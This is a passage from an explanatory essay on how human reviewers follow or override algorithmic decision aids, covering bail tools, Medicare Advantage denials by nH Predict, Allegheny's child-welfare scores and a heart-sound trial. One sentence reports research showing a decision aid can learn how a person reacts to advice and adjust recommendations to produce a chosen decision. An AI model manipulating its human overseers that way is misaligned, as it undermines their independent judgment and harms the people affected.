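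Aghion and Tirole can explain rubber-stamping without assuming that anybody is lazy or afraid. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Each of them would find at least one project disastrous. The subordinate proposes the project he likes best. The superior can always overrule him, but this makes sense only if she has learned enough to pick a better one. Suppose she is informed with probability E and he is informed with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

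EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers the decisions she makes herself, and the second covers those he makes in her name. When she is uninformed, her best choice is to approve his proposal, because it benefits her on average and an option she picked blindly might be the disastrous one.

When a reviewer uses a decision aid, the reviewer is the superior and the aid is the subordinate. The fraction α measures how well the aid's objective serves the purpose of the decision. Suppose the reviewer has time to study one file in ten, and the aid makes a recommendation on every file. If α is 0.9, she achieves 91% of what she could by studying every file (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If the objective is badly misspecified and α is 0.5, she achieves 55%. In both cases she approves the aid's recommendations on the other nine files without studying them, so a high approval rate is not evidence that the aid has the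 right objective.

Approving a decision aid's recommendations without review is harder to defend than doing the same for a human subordinate. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates with more control put more effort into finding good projects, but software does not try harder when reviewers trust it. The uninformed superior in their model also has no better option than to approve, whereas a reviewer often has a safe default, such as paying for another week of care until she can read the file. If she has that option and still approves a recommendation to stop care without reading the file, ignorance cannot fully explain her decision.

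When a reviewer loses control over decisions, the people who chose the target and the managers who set her workload gain it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority down a hierarchy. An agency that doubles its reviewers' caseload therefore increases the effect of the developer's target on outcomes, although everyone's formal powers stay the same. A developer could also steer reviewers deliberately. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) shows that an algorithm that has learned how a person responds to advice can sometimes adjust its recommendations to produce a chosen decision.

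### What it costs to disagree

Even a well-informed reviewer may sign a recommendation she thinks is wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how this can happen. In the model, a recommendation changes a person's beliefs by giving her evidence, and it can also change the personal consequences of a mistake. For example, a doctor who skips a test and misses a disease may be in more trouble if the software had recommended the test.

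Mistakes made by overriding a recommendation can bring more audits, public criticism or malpractice suits than mistakes made by following one. They can also feel worse. People tend to judge outcomes against a reference point and to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If a person treats the recommended action as the reference point, a mistake she made by departing from it will feel worse than the same mistake made by following it. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will feel such a mistake as if it were twice as serious.

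A small example shows what this does to patients. A reviewer has to decide whether an insurer keeps paying for a patient's care. After considering everything, including the software's recommendation, she thinks the patient needs more care with probability p. Wrongly stopping care costs 10 and wrongly continuing it costs 2, counting the harm to the patient and the waste of money on one scale. If she stops, the expected cost is 10p. If she continues, it is 2(1 − p). She should continue when

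10p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/6

Now suppose the software recommends stopping, and the reviewer's manager criticises her whenever she continues care that turns out to have been unnecessary. This adds 3 to her cost of being wrong in that direction, so she continues only when

10p > 5(1 − p), or p > 1/3

A harsher manager might charge her 3 for every departure from "stop", including those that prove right. She then continues only when

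10p > 2(1 − p) + 3, or p > 5/12

The patients and their illnesses are the same in all three cases. With a penalty for mistaken departures, patients whose chance of needing care is between 1/6 and 1/3 go without it. A penalty for every departure raises the upper limit of that range to 5/12.

| Patient's chance of needing more care | No penalty | Penalty for mistaken departures | Penalty for every departure |
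|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 25% | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| 40% | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| 60% | Continue | Continue | Continue |

Under either penalty, about 25 of every 100 patients in the 25% row go without care they need. Under the harsher penalty, about 40 of every 100 in the 40% row do. This can happen even if the reviewer understands the software. If she also gave its recommendation too much weight as evidence, which is automation bias, she would underestimate p and more patients would lose care.

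The two kinds of penalty differ most when they are large. If a manager punishes only mistaken departures, the reviewer will still continue care for a patient who certainly needs it, because she cannot be wrong. If every departure brings a penalty of more than 10, she will stop care even for that patient. McLaughlin and Spiess think a flat penalty may be less realistic in the settings they discuss, but they note that it fits an organisation that penalises departures whatever the outcome. Omar, the home-care reviewer whose manager would dismiss him for refusing to sign, faces this kind of penalty.

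McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that as the extra penalty for wrongly departing from a recommendation rises, people comply more often and their decisions get worse or stay the same. They call this over-adherence. It wastes information that only the person has, such as something she noticed when she met the patient. It does the most damage in uncertain cases, where she has the most reason to worry about being wrong.

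People can make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one when the penalty is high and the software knows much less than they do. Without a penalty, a recommendation they understood correctly could not make their decisions worse, because they could ignore it when it was uninformative.

A penalty can also favour patients. If the software recommends continuing care and the reviewer faces an extra penalty of 3 for wrongly stopping it, her threshold for approving care falls from 1/6 to 2/15. She will then approve care for a few patients who would otherwise have fallen just short of the threshold.

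The proof that compliance does harm depends on the assumption that the reviewer and the designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that pressure to comply might improve decisions if they disagree. An insurer could defend such pressure by claiming that its reviewers are too generous, which is reasonable when the software has the right objective. If the objective is wrong, the reviewer may be the one who judges the mistakes correctly, and the pressure then pushes her away from the better decision.

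### When software should stay silent

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the software to reduce over-adherence. If reviewers are reluctant to overrule "stop", the software should generally recommend stopping less often than would be best for reviewers who aren't reluctant. It could also withhold its recommendation in borderline cases. They cite Shashikumar and colleagues, who proposed training a sepsis prediction algorithm to answer "I don't know".

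One of the paper's examples, put in terms of a doctor deciding whether to order a test, shows how hiding information can help. The doctor and the software have separate evidence about each patient, scored from 0 to 1 with every score equally likely, and the chance of illness is the average of the two scores. A needless test and a missed illness are equally bad. But if the doctor misses an illness after the software gave a score above 0.5, she personally suffers three times the usual loss.

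The doctor will then test every patient with a software score above 0.5, whatever her own evidence suggests. For example, a patient with a software score of 0.6 and a doctor's score of 0 has a 30% chance of being ill. It would be better to skip the test, but she orders it to protect herself. If the software shows nothing for scores between 0.3 and 0.7, she has to rely on her own evidence and skips the test.

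Hiding the software's score also causes some mistakes. If the software's score is 0.65 and the doctor's is 0.45, the chance of illness is 55% and she should order the test, but she will skip it if she sees only her own score. On these numbers, hiding the middle 40% of scores still removes about two-thirds of the loss from defensive testing after counting the new mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the doctor treats a hidden score as neutral and that nobody punishes her more than usual for errors she makes without one. A hospital would need to ensure that the second assumption holds. The calculation also assumes that the software predicts the right thing, and withholding scores is much less useful when it doesn't. An algorithm that uses cost as a proxy for need can predict with high confidence that a patient will cost little. Since it would withhold scores only when its cost predictions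 were uncertain, it would still give a low score to a sick patient on whom the health system spends too little.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Evidence that recommendations affect people in this way is hard to find because software usually delivers a prediction and a recommendation together. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception in Kentucky, where judges had access to predictions of defendants' risk before the state began recommending what to do with them.

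Within 24 hours after someone was booked into jail, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court as low, moderate or high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post bail money to be released. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Officers still calculated the risk levels in the same way, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

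Albright compares two theories of how the recommendation affects judges. If it only gives them information, judges who already knew the risk level would carry on as before. If it also protects them from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, they would require money bail from fewer low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who made a mistake by following the law could say that the legislature had recommended the decision.

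Across about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, judges' use of release without money bail rose by around 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. That is an upper bound on the recommendation's effect, because the law also required officers to report the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, she attributes a 30–40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

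She also found that release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so hearing the label should have made little difference.

These results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than convey the risk level, but weaker evidence that it worked by reducing judges' fear of blame, because Albright did not measure what judges expected to happen to them after a mistake. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because following it was easiest. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with lower liability for errors, and her abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025,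 according to Albright's CV.

Some anecdotes in the paper do support the idea that people follow recommendations to avoid blame. Observers in New York City heard judges announce that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist described feeling nervous about liability when software labels a student high-risk.

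The Kentucky law also shows how much a recommendation can depend on choices that the prediction doesn't determine, such as the cutoff score. Before the law, judges had released 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the legislature could have recommended release without money bail for checklist scores below 4. It chose a cutoff of 14 instead, so the recommendation covered 90% of cases.

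Judges often refused to follow the recommendations. In slides from an earlier version of the work, Albright reports that after the law took effect, 46% of white defendants and 36.7% of Black defendants were released without money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation and required money bail from everyone else, the figures would have been 94.8% and 91.5%. Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. So people can use a formal right to refuse in practice when it takes only a few words to exercise, and they can use it badly.

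The effect on jail was also smaller than the change in bail might suggest. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia aimed at jailing fewer low-risk offenders had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied tremendously in how closely they followed the tools. This is compatible with Albright's findings on money bail, because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay might have paid and gone home anyway.

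Judges in Kentucky could easily override the recommendation, which was lenient toward defendants. An insurer's software can recommend against claimants, and the insurer's reviewers may risk much more by overriding it.

### nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that covers more than 31 million Americans in place of traditional Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people. Traditional Medicare typically entitles a patient who has spent three days in hospital to up to 100 days in a nursing home. Medicare Advantage plans have more freedom to restrict care, and many hired the company NaviHealth to manage it. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated NaviHealth in a series of articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

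NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then estimates the patient's mobility, mental capacity and medical needs, and predicts the length of stay and a discharge date. The forecast could help a family plan for the patient's return home. But Medicare requires a decision about whether this patient still needs skilled care, and how long similar patients stayed is only a rough guide to that. Some may have left too soon because their insurer stopped paying, while others may have stayed too long because Medicare's rules allowed it, as NaviHealth's founder, Tom Scully, believes many did.

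Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin who lived alone, had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Software predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to medical notes from that month, June 2019, she was in extreme pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

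Two days before the denial, a medical director at NaviHealth had cited the 16.6 days in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage. This was a mistake, because a forecast of when a patient will recover is a poor reason to believe that she has recovered when her notes show that she hasn't. Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, while she fought the decision. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. She died shortly before Christmas 2022.

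Anyone who read Walter's file could have seen the problem, whereas the evidence of a problem with the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied lay in a comparison across thousands of patients. The people who approved Walter's denial therefore cannot use Joan's excuse that the relevant facts were out of reach.

Later reports suggest why staff might follow a forecast that a patient's file contradicts. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that the company told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to less than 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's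 entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees risked losing their jobs if they did not keep almost exactly to the predictions. *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*, a KFF Health News summary of STAT's November article, describes pressure to end payments "in lockstep" with the software.

The change from 3% to 1% matters a great deal to the case manager. For a stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. The award entry describes the target as overall, so it may have applied to an average across patients. In that case, a manager with 20 patients, each forecast to stay 16.6 days, has 332 projected days in total. A 3% margin would let her give one patient about ten extra days, but a 1% margin leaves just over three, so if anyone needs another week she must send other patients home early.

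If these reports are right, NaviHealth's staff faced something close to the flat charge in the threshold example, because a stay that ran past the forecast counted against the target whether or not the patient needed it. For an employee who fears dismissal, that charge could easily outweigh the harm to a stranger, even one who clearly needs care. The physicians may have had another reason to defer, since a doctor with many cases and little time to study them is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

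The targets cannot explain every case. Security Health Plan denied Walter's care in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth, and the reports of targets concern the company under UnitedHealth. Ross and Herman also describe Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare patient who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to stay off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after that. An outside organisation that reviews Medicare appeals upheld the denial, but a judge later ordered full payment of the bill, almost $40,000 for a stay of nearly three months. The outside reviewers did not work for NaviHealth, and there is no report that they had a target to meet.

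NaviHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told STAT that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan, and uses the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. The company also called the predicted lengths of stay "estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients*. NaviHealth may be right about formal authority, since a person with the right to decide otherwise could have signed every denial. But the employees' accounts concern real authority, and the company's statements do not explain why it would hold staff to a target based on estimates.

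No one knows how many patients lost care because of the targets. Federal records show that insurers or outside reviewers eventually overturn most denials of skilled nursing care that patients appeal, but patients with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all denials. NaviHealth has not published any study of how well nH Predict performs. The algorithm's forecasts could also shape decisions without patients knowing. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told STAT that she often sees the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

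In late 2023, the estates of two people who had been denied coverage sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Futurism reported at the time that they alleged the company should have known how inaccurate nH Predict was and that it broke its contract with patients by using it. But by the employees' account, inaccuracy was only part of the problem. Even a forecast that is right on average will be too short for some patients, and a company that holds every stay close to the forecast will send those patients home before they are ready.

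## Do people refuse the right recommendations?

Without the 1% target, NaviHealth's case managers could have overruled any forecast they thought was too short. That would have helped their patients only if the managers had picked the right forecasts to overrule. A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random is acting independently but doesn't help anyone.

People sometimes accept wrong recommendations and sometimes reject right ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than the person. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*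 (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. To detect either bias, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong, not only how often people overrode them.

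### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

A software fault made this possible for a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict, for every child in a report, whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. The tool converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

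For a time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so a family with a long history of child-welfare involvement could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers saw and did up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

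The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it was introduced, but their choice of cases changed. Among cases that would have been labeled mandatory if scored correctly, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also departed from it often. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because the score was wrong. The difference is fairly small. Some of the investigations of wrongly labelled families were probably justified, since a family that should have scored 17 is hardly low-risk and the call itself may have been alarming.

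The workers did better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, against about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high had no such clear effect outside the top group. Judges in Maryland seem to have shown the opposite pattern. In a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges discounted sentencing recommendations that human error had made too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

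The home visits that followed suggest the Allegheny workers were finding families who needed help. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the rest. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers turned down, so those decisions can't be checked in the same way.

The workers had the information they needed to go against a bad score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had time to look, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access and experience both mattered, but they could not test this because the county did not vary either one. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

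The tool displayed only a score, without its inputs. Seeing the inputs might have alerted workers to the false zeros or persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

The workers may not have noticed that scores were wrong. A worker who ordered an investigation after reading the records and hearing a frightening story, without considering the score, would produce the same statistics. Although the workers made up for many of the errors, they apparently did not realise that the tool was broken. The county found the fault some time after the launch, and until then the same zeros could affect later families' scores.

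### Judges against a bail algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse with their overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for things like a defendant's age and previous convictions, and recommends jail for roughly the riskiest 16%. Judges rejected 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of those to release. The detailed figures are from the 2023 working paper, and the published abstract gives the same main result.

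The researchers measured accuracy by pretrial misconduct, which means missing a required court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. A lenient judge releases more people and may therefore see more misconduct without being any worse at judging risk. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been among the 80 with the lowest scores. The measure for judge *j* is

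ΔM = M(judge *j*) − M(algorithm at judge *j*'s release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A positive number means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

As in the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. It again helps that cases were assigned almost at random, here among judges working at similar times. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their records show how nearly all such defendants behave. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everybody.

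This method gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm would release, who make up just over 80% of the total. A judge who released the same share of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17% among them would have done 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

By this measure, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

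The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, about 13 people, committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7%, or about 15 people, would have done so. The total would have risen but the rate would have fallen, because the 17 people in jail were, on average, safer to release than the 83 outside.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

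The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime committed while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly moved. Years of experience did not predict who would do well, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. That group was loosely defined, since it included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

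The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that call workers are better at this than judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the faulty one. They did not test whether the workers improved on the correct score, which is the test most of the judges failed. The judges also had less information. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing that followed generally lasted less than five minutes.

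The judges' poor results may not apply to other algorithms either. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool. In that study, the tool's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' decisions and were needlessly harsh.

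### Whether a judge with another goal counts as mistaken

A judge might release a risky defendant who would lose his job if jailed. That judge would score as less accurate than the algorithm because the method measures only misconduct. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges are explicitly told this. They accept that this reply would fail for sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several goals.

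The researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, in case some judges cared more about one kind of misconduct than another, and found similar results each time. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also checked whether less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, but more accurate judges tended to be fairer too. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group they examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

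These checks make it unlikely that other goals explain most of the result, but they do not rule out every such goal, because the researchers did not run separate comparisons by employment or family status. A judge who ignored the law to spare defendants with young children would still be mistaken for an unskilled one. Arrest figures also depend partly on where the police patrol. The result for missed court dates is reassuring on this point because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, failure to appear is less sensitive to police resources.

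Estimates of how many judges make mistakes can depend heavily on how much the researcher assumes about judges' goals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan, who reanalysed the bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used but assumed less about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This does not contradict the 90% figure, because it is a minimum and comes from different data, but it is the safer figure for anyone who doubts that bail judges care only about what the law tells them to.

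### A heart-sound aid that got worse

Doctors who listen to a heartbeat can hear all the evidence themselves, which ought to make a wrong recommendation easier to reject. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The instructions gave its accuracy in validation as 96%.

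In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. The aid was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the sound wave shown also came from a different recording than the sound played, as a further clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half had to listen and give their own answer first, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this second procedure "cognitive forcing", and the researchers expected it to help people catch the errors.

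Within a single session, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In the first ten, always agreeing with the aid would have scored 90%, so participants must have relied on it too little and rejected some good advice. In the last ten, the aid was always wrong, and participants relied on it too much, rejecting its recommendations only 58% of the time.

The trial gives no evidence that making people answer before they see the recommendation protects them from a failing system. In the last ten cases, people who answered first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The 12.5-point gap may be partly chance, because its standard error is about 7 points, with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores.

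In the judge-first group, the answers people gave before seeing the recommendation were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the loss of accuracy came after they saw it. Their confidence in those initial answers still fell, and sooner than their trust in the aid. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they and the aid disagreed. The trial procedure they describe includes no feedback on whether an answer was right, so a run of disagreements could equally have meant that the aid was failing or that the person was doing badly.

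Afterwards, only six of the 48 people mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported noticing a decline. A hospital that relies on doctors' complaints to detect a failing system could therefore take a long time to discover the problem.

Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge limits to the trial. Participants could not examine the patient, the decline was unusually fast, and the last ten cases combined two faults whose effects nobody can separate. Real systems also seldom become wrong about everything. But a doctor with patients waiting has less time to replay a heartbeat than these participants had.

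Making a judgment before seeing an aid's suggestion can work well when the aid is good. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, depending on the doctor, but sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. It seems that people asked for a first opinion remain open to persuasion, which helps only if the adviser is usually right when they are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. It also cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

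Doctors may also choose badly which recommendations to refuse. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they frequently dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and accept incorrect ones that fit what they already believed. A doctor with this habit would override suggestions fairly often and so look independent in the statistics.

### Tools that judges ignore

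Some people never consider a recommendation, so they neither follow nor reject it. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 that sorts defendants by their risk of reconviction within three years of release. If the risk is low or high, the judge sees a small box reading "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report. Otherwise the box reads "NA".

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". The state sentencing commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentences.

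Pruss counts this as algorithm aversion, but she argues that personal distrust of algorithms cannot explain it, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. She blames the organisation around the tool. Counties already had their own habits about when to order background reports, and judges received poor information about the tool. After years of public criticism, the commission had also removed most of the details a judge might have found interesting. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk, and those who did probably knew more about risk tools than most, so awareness among judges generally may be even lower.

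Ignoring a tool protects defendants if the tool is bad but deprives them of its help if it is good. It also leaves the tool in place. Pruss notes that the Pennsylvania system may have created extra work for probation departments and longer waits in jail for defendants, even though hardly anyone used it to make decisions.

Judges generally show little sign of automation bias, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. In the first randomised field trial of a bail tool, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. Presumably they would have made many of the same decisions without them. In Virginia, a sentencing tool lost influence over the years.

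The main exception so far is Kentucky, where Albright found that judges became more lenient once the law recommended it. Judges may be unusual, since they have a tradition of independence and a public role, while NaviHealth's case managers had to meet a target and answer to a boss.

### Detecting a wrong objective

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers identified wrong recommendations by comparing them with the outcome the system was supposed to predict. The standard in Allegheny County was the score the same model would have given with correct inputs, in the bail study it was the misconduct the algorithm was meant to predict, and in the heart-sound trial it was the diagnosis recorded in the dataset. The results therefore concern faulty inputs and poor predictions, and they do not show whether people can detect a misspecified objective.

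If the objective is wrong, the same methods could even count good overrides as bad ones. Suppose a doctor at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gave ten places to very ill patients with low predicted spending, passing over ten healthier patients who would cost more. An evaluator who used spending as the outcome would record ten bad overrides. The Allegheny results have a milder version of this weakness. Removals and repeat calls depend on what neighbours, teachers and officials do, as well as on how much danger a child is in. If they are poor measures of danger, a worker who agrees with the correctly calculated score misjudges danger in the same way.

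De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn against using adherence to measure trust, because risk is only one of the things a call worker should consider. A worker may trust the score completely and still decide against an investigation because one took place last month.

The best evidence here that people correct for a narrow objective comes from sentencing in Virginia. Pruss cites research by Stevenson and Doleac showing that the state's risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but that they systematically departed from it. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people think it also calls for mercy, which a risk score leaves out. The judges could see this from the defendant's age, which was in the file, and from their knowledge that sentences have purposes besides reducing risk. In using their discretion, however, they also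 gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score.

In Pennsylvania, people objected to the target itself. The state's sentencing tool originally predicted rearrest. Between 2017 and 2019, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. Some argued that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling by police, and the commission changed the target to reconviction. This only partly fixed the problem, since most convictions begin with an arrest. But because the commission had told the public what the tool would predict, critics were able to spot the fault before any judge had used it.

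In Obermeyer's study, the patient's chart gave doctors no clue that the objective was wrong, and the flaw in the target wasn't obvious. So a wrong objective seems easiest to detect when the missing goal is familiar and the evidence is visible in a single case. Three examples are too few to be sure, but an experiment could test this.

The home-care agency from the earlier example would make a good setting. Researchers could recruit experienced reviewers and give each 100 old files, so no real applicant would be affected. A panel would first visit the applicants and agree on how many hours of care each needs. The researchers would then randomly assign each reviewer to one of three decision aids.

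| Decision aid | What it predicts | Errors in 100 files | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Hours needed | None | No fault to find |
| Faulty inputs | Hours needed | 20 awards too low, spread across districts | In the applicant's own file |
| Wrong objective | Hours that similar people received before | 20 awards too low, all in one district | In a comparison between districts |

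The two faulty aids would fall short by the same total number of hours, so any difference in how well reviewers corrected them would come from the kind of fault, not its size. Within each group, a third of the reviewers would get only the recommendation, a third would also get a sentence stating what the aid predicts, and the rest would get both of these and a table comparing past awards with assessed need in each district.

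For reviewers with a faulty aid, the main measure would be the share of wrong recommendations they override minus the share of right ones they override. Someone who rejects 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 80 right ones scores 60% − 10%, or 50 percentage points. Someone who rejects half of each scores zero. The researchers would also count how often reviewers with the sound aid overrode it needlessly, because telling people about a system's target might make them suspicious of a sound system.

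Each reviewer would have a form for reporting a fault in the aid as a whole. A reviewer could correct all 20 awards, as the Allegheny workers corrected many of theirs, and still leave the fault in place for everyone whose file went to a colleague. In the heart-sound trial, 12.5% of participants mentioned the fault without prompting. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 37.5%, the experiment would need about 46 reviewers in each of its nine groups, or 414 altogether. A large agency or several small ones could supply that many.

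If reviewers corrected the faulty inputs but missed the wrong objective until they saw the comparison table, the agency should give them the table rather than waste money on more time with each file. If the table made no difference, the agency would have to assign someone else to check the target. The experiment would work only where a panel can agree on what the decision is for. A panel could probably do that for hours of care, but not for a just sentence, where judges who depart from the score might disagree with the panel and be right.

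## Which working arrangements make refusal possible?

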